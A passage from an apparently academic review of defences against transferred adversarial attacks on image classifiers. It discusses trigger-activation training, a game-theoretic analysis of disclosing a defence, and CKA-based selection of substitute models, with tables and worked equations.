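Alam and colleagues also test an attacker who knows both networks and follows a mixture of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, this attacker succeeded more often than the uninformed one as the perturbation budget grew. The researchers respond that the changes become visible at larger budgets. However, they used only a single-step attack, and an attacker who knows the fixed shuffle could run PGD on both networks together. Their paper cites an earlier finding that a group of weak defences can be defeated by attacking all its members at once.

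### A pattern added to every picture

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, train a network f that works only after the owner adds a fixed pattern τ, the trigger, to the picture. The deployed model computes f(x + τ). Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L( f(x + τ), y ) + KL( f(x), equal probabilities )

The first is small when the network classifies the triggered picture correctly, and the second is small when the network guesses on the picture without the trigger. The trigger can be a random pattern that moves each value up or down by ε_t, or the trainer can optimize it together with the network. Either way, removing the trigger raises the loss quickly, and a substitute's gradient is unlikely to point in the direction that removes it.

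Yu and colleagues support the idea with a first-order argument. With C classes, guessing gives a loss of log C, while the loss with the trigger is close to zero. If the loss is linear in between, a perturbation of size ε can undo at most a fraction ε/ε_t of the trigger's effect:

average loss under attack ≤ (ε/ε_t) · log C

For ten classes, ε = 8 and ε_t = 64, the bound is 0.29. But the proof multiplies the perturbation by the average gradient over all images, which is valid only if the attacker changes every image in the same way. If the gradient at one pixel is +3 for half the images and −3 for the other half, the average is zero and the pixel adds nothing to the bound. An attacker can still increase the loss on every image by raising the pixel in the first half and lowering it in the second. The proof also uses no property of transfer, so if it held for ordinary adversarial examples, it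 would limit white-box attacks too. The paper reports no standard white-box test.

The next table gives accuracy with a learned trigger and with PGD-based adversarial training. Each of the two attack columns averages results over four iterative attacks at 8/255, two of which use neither momentum nor resizing. In the last column, the attacker trains the substitutes by the same method as the target.

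| Dataset and defence | Clean | Ordinary substitutes | Substitutes trained like the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83% | 82% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger | 92% | 83% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 55% | 54% | 41% |
| CIFAR-100, trigger | 69% | 58% | 41% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, adversarial training | 57% | 56% | 46% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, trigger | 77% | 69% | 61% |

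The trigger lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 5 points compared with an undefended network. Networks with the trigger had the highest accuracy under attack from ordinary substitutes, but mainly because they started higher. They lost 8 to 11 points, while adversarially trained networks lost about one. When the attacker copied the training method, networks with the trigger no longer led on either CIFAR dataset but still led on the ImageNet subset.

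A small trigger can also be removed. If ε_t and the attacker's budget are both 8/255, anyone who learns the pattern can subtract it, and the network can then only guess on every picture. Larger triggers prevent complete removal, but the fixed trigger's protection against PGD stopped improving beyond 16/255, even though the bound predicts further gains.

### Does hiding the defence help?

All these defences work less well against an attacker who knows about them. Fenaux and colleagues ask how much an owner loses by revealing only whether the model is defended. They model this as a zero-sum game in which the attacker picks an undefended or defended substitute and the owner picks an undefended or defended target. The payoffs come from their transfer measurements, in this case the target's error rate on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM.

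| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

No fixed pair of choices is stable, so both sides have to randomise. If the owner always defends, the attacker prefers a defended substitute, but against that substitute the owner would do slightly better with an undefended model.

Let p be the probability that the attacker uses an undefended substitute. The attacker chooses p so that the owner gains nothing by favouring either kind of target:

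58.16p + 34.84(1 − p) = 30.01p + 36.41(1 − p)

This simplifies to 29.72p = 1.57, so p is 5.28%. Let q be the probability that the owner deploys an undefended model. The owner makes the attacker's two options equally good:

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives 29.72q = 6.40, so q is 21.53%. Putting p back into the first equation gives the value of the game, an error rate of 36.07%.

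If the owner has to pick one kind of model and announce it, the attacker's best reply causes a 58.16% error rate on an undefended target and 36.41% on a defended one, so the owner picks the defended model. Disclosure raises the error rate from 36.07% to 36.41%, a difference of 0.34 points, or about 17 of the 5,000 test images.

The owner loses only 0.34 points through disclosure because a sensible attacker hardly needs the information. Secrecy would gain the owner 6.40 points if it led the attacker to use an undefended substitute, but the attacker's best strategy already uses a defended one about 95% of the time. The loss also depends on undefended targets doing just 1.57 points better than defended ones against defended substitutes, mostly because they make fewer mistakes on clean images. On CIFAR-10, defended targets did slightly better in that comparison, so the owner's best strategy is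 always to defend, and disclosure loses nothing.

Across nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure weakened the defence in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. If the attacker can also choose the attack method, disclosure weakens the defence by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, but their model of transparency rules out announcing a random policy. An owner could publish the 21.53% figure and still draw the model at random for each picture. Both of the attacker's options would then give 36.07%, the same as under secrecy. The 0.34-point loss therefore comes from giving up randomness, and disclosing the policy does no harm as long as the individual draws stay secret.

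The game also assumes that every picture is an attack. Undefended ImageNet models are 4.12 points more accurate than defended ones on clean pictures. With the payoffs above and a disclosed choice, the two kinds of model make the same number of errors when about 16% of pictures are attacks. Below that share the undefended model makes fewer, though an error caused by an attacker may do far more harm than an ordinary one. An attacker might craft one example on both kinds of substitute at once, or resubmit a picture until the random draw favours the attack, but the game allows neither. It also leaves out any benefits of disclosure, such as letting outsiders check the defence.

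### Estimating the risk before release

An owner who wants to measure a model's exposure to transferred attacks cannot test every possible substitute. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing a few, chosen by their similarity to the target as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester shows both networks the same images and records how similar each network's internal responses are for every pair of images. CKA compares these two sets of similarities and gives a score between 0 and 1.

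The tester then picks at least one substitute with a score above about 0.55 and at least one below about 0.35, and preferably five or more in total. These thresholds were chosen because most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. The tester runs attacks from all the chosen substitutes and fits a regression to the results to estimate the risk. Similar substitutes should reveal the weaknesses that transfer most easily, and dissimilar ones should reveal others.

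Cox and Bunzel propose this method but do not test it. They do not specify the regression's inputs, its form or the quantity it predicts, so readers cannot yet compute a risk figure from the paper. They rely on earlier work for the link between CKA and transfer, and the evidence for that link is mixed. In Alam and colleagues' tests, the detector with the lower CKA score also shared fewer adversarial examples with the main network, but the tests compared very few models. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers many more convolutional networks. It reports that similarity was lower for complex designs such as DenseNet, but also that complex networks were more vulnerable to some transferred attacks, so low similarity may not mean low risk.

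CKA also gives the same score whichever of two models is the substitute, while transfer often depends on the direction, and it compares responses to images rather than the gradients that attacks follow. A tester could satisfy both thresholds without trying a robust substitute, the kind most effective against robust targets. PubDef's experiments suggest that it is safer to use at least one substitute from each type of training and to report the worst result along with the average, since a capable attacker will look for the substitute that works best.
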